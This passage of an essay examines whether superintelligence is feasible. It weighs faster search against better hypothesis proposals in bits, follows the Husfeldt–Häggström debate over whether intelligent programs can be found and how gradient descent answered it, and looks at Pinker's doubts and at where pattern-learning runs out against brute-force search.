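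Tetlock's results show that most people forecast well below the ceiling, but they don't show how far below it the best forecasters are, so Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the best ones. The comparison of AI systems and researchers on questions about inequality also gives them some support, since the pooled human predictions about single features were at least as good as the pooled AI predictions. But mathematics is much more like chess. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on chance, and AI systems have solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Human limits were therefore holding back at least one large field far more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

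### Faster search and better proposals

A mind with enough evidence may still not find the answer in time. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers should care how efficiently a computer can solve a problem, not just whether it can. The pseudonymous *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* applies this idea to the falling apple. It doubts that any superintelligence could extract the law of gravity from three frames, even if they contained enough information to identify it.

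The author's example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A map contains all the information you need, but even 20 cities have about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible round trips. The author is too pessimistic in thinking that an exact answer for a few hundred cities is out of reach. In 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip. They could rule out vast numbers of trips at once because this problem, like many real ones, was much easier than the worst case.

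Speed alone doesn't help much. A million is about $2^{20}$, so a machine that tests hypotheses a million times faster than people can cover about 20 more bits of blind search in the same time. That is enough if people were within 20 bits of the answer, but it makes hardly any difference if they were 200 bits away.

Better proposals can save a similar amount. On the list-rule puzzles, going from the earlier program's 500,000 candidates to the later system's five proposals saves about 17 bits.

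Unlike the gain from speed, the gain from better proposals can also grow with the size of the problem. Suppose a hypothesis has several parts, each part could be any of 100 things, and a learner can only test the whole hypothesis. A machine that is a million times faster can handle exactly three more parts in the same time, because $100^3$ is a million. A learner who knows enough to narrow each part down to two options reduces the search by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 bits, for every part.

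| Parts in the hypothesis | Bits of blind search | Bits left after a millionfold speed-up | Bits left with two options for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 66 | 47 | 10 |
| 100 | 664 | 644 | 100 |

With ten parts, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, and the fast machine would take as long to test them all as a person would take to test $10^{14}$. The knowledgeable learner has only 1,024 to test and could do it on paper. With a hundred parts, both would need some way to test the parts separately.

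Knowledge like this has to come from somewhere. The post on inference speed gives the example of Go, which has far too many possible games for a program to try them all. The programs that beat the best players considered a limited number of move sequences, but they picked better ones because they had learned from a huge number of earlier games. Similarly, someone who can multiply large numbers quickly has usually memorised the table for small ones. If a system skips some of the steps needed to discover gravity, it must already know something that lets it skip them. The post concludes that a mind that starts with no knowledge cannot become superintelligent from a few observations.

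It isn't clear how much a mind has to learn first. One reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much knowledge a baby can inherit. Yet toddlers need far fewer examples than current AI systems do. The author had not known the figure was so low, and accepted that smaller learning systems might be possible, but suspected that the complicated process of turning DNA into a brain adds information.

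Another advantage of machines is that developers can copy them. A human expert takes decades to acquire a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and each student has to acquire it again. A laboratory that has trained one good model can run thousands of copies the same day, although the copies will all tend to miss the same hypotheses.

### Programs that exist but that nobody can find

Finding a superintelligent program is a search problem. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"), the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) imagines a library of every possible computer program. He accepts that one of them is probably far more intelligent than any human, since it would be remarkable if evolution had already produced the best possible mind. But he argues that we may never find it.

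Husfeldt's programs use an alphabet of up to 128 characters. A computer that had checked a billion programs every second since the Big Bang would not yet have checked every 13-character program. Using a million such computers would extend the search by fewer than three characters, which is still well short of the 23 characters in the program that prints "Hello, world!"

Evolution found the human brain without trying everything, so there must be some path through the library. Husfeldt called this path a gradient and said we don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. He thought machine learning was unlikely to do so. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define.

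The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, agreed that exhaustive search was hopeless, but argued that the library of possible programs must have a good deal of structure, or programmers could never write anything useful. People can imitate evolution's small steps and also use their own intelligence to take large ones. He thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps much sooner, but did not say whether machine learning would produce it.

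In the comments, Husfeldt roughly estimated that simulating Einstein's brain would take 100 billion computers, allowing for every neuron to interact with every other. Another reader pointed out that a neuron has only about a thousand connections. If a brain has $10^{14}$ connections, and each needs updating 100 times a second at one operation per update, about ten million of Husfeldt's computers would be enough. Nobody knows whether one operation is realistic, but the example shows how much knowing the structure of a problem can reduce the work.

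The record since 2015 favours Häggström. A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and no computer could try every combination of them. A training program runs the network on some examples and calculates, for every number at once, whether a slight increase would make the errors larger or smaller. It then moves each number a little in the better direction and repeats with new examples. Each step takes only a few times as much work as running the network. Mathematicians call these directions a gradient, so machine learning follows the kind of path that Husfeldt thought nobody could follow. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström credits this approach, known as deep learning, with the sudden acceleration of AI over the past decade.

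Husfeldt imagined asking a program that matched Einstein's brain to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Eleven years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude models, which Anthropic had trained by gradient descent.

Husfeldt was still right that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Gradients work for neural networks because changing the weights slightly usually changes the errors only slightly, whereas changing one character in an ordinary program usually breaks it. The most intelligent programs in the library may be ones that can't be found by following gradients.

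The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted in 2022 that superintelligence was possible. He compared it to Superman's powers, which are easy to imagine but which no physiology could produce. He argued that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems, and that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy had all kept the human brain small. He added that evolution didn't shape the brain for algebraic number theory, so it would be surprising if it were anywhere near the physical limit on intelligence.

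Aaronson's argument is a good reason to think that better minds are possible, but not that they would be vastly better. Sotala adds some evidence that more ability keeps helping, at least among people. A long-term study followed young people in the top 1% of ability. Of the most able quarter of this group, 3% later got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the least able quarter. Pinker's general claim looks weaker after 2026, when a single model solved problems in many branches of mathematics without separate engineering for each branch. His remark about cancer holds up better, because there are not half a trillion examples of cured diseases for a model to learn from.

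### Insight and brute force

How far a good proposer can get depends on whether a subject has patterns to learn. Chess has plenty, such as attacking two pieces at once, and grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's. But computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces by going through them all. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can't see the point of many of the moves, and there may be no explanation except that every alternative is worse.

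A machine's advantage soon runs out where there are no patterns. In chess, each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100. Computers have completely solved endgames with up to seven pieces, and one a million times more powerful could reach only about ten of the 32 pieces in a full game.

A cure for a disease of old age could depend on patterns that run through much of biology. A machine that had learned those patterns might propose in a day a cure that people would have taken a century to think of. But the cure could instead depend on the exact behaviour of thousands of molecules, with no shorter way to describe it. Each extra molecule would then multiply the number of possibilities to search, and the machine would get only a little further than people before it got stuck.

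Researchers can't easily tell in advance which kind of problem they are facing. The 2026 results suggest that open problems in mathematics have many patterns a machine can learn, because a model that tries at most a few hundred thousand ideas can't find a long proof by brute force. Biologists don't yet know whether the same is true of their problems, and they will have to test many proposals in the laboratory to find out.
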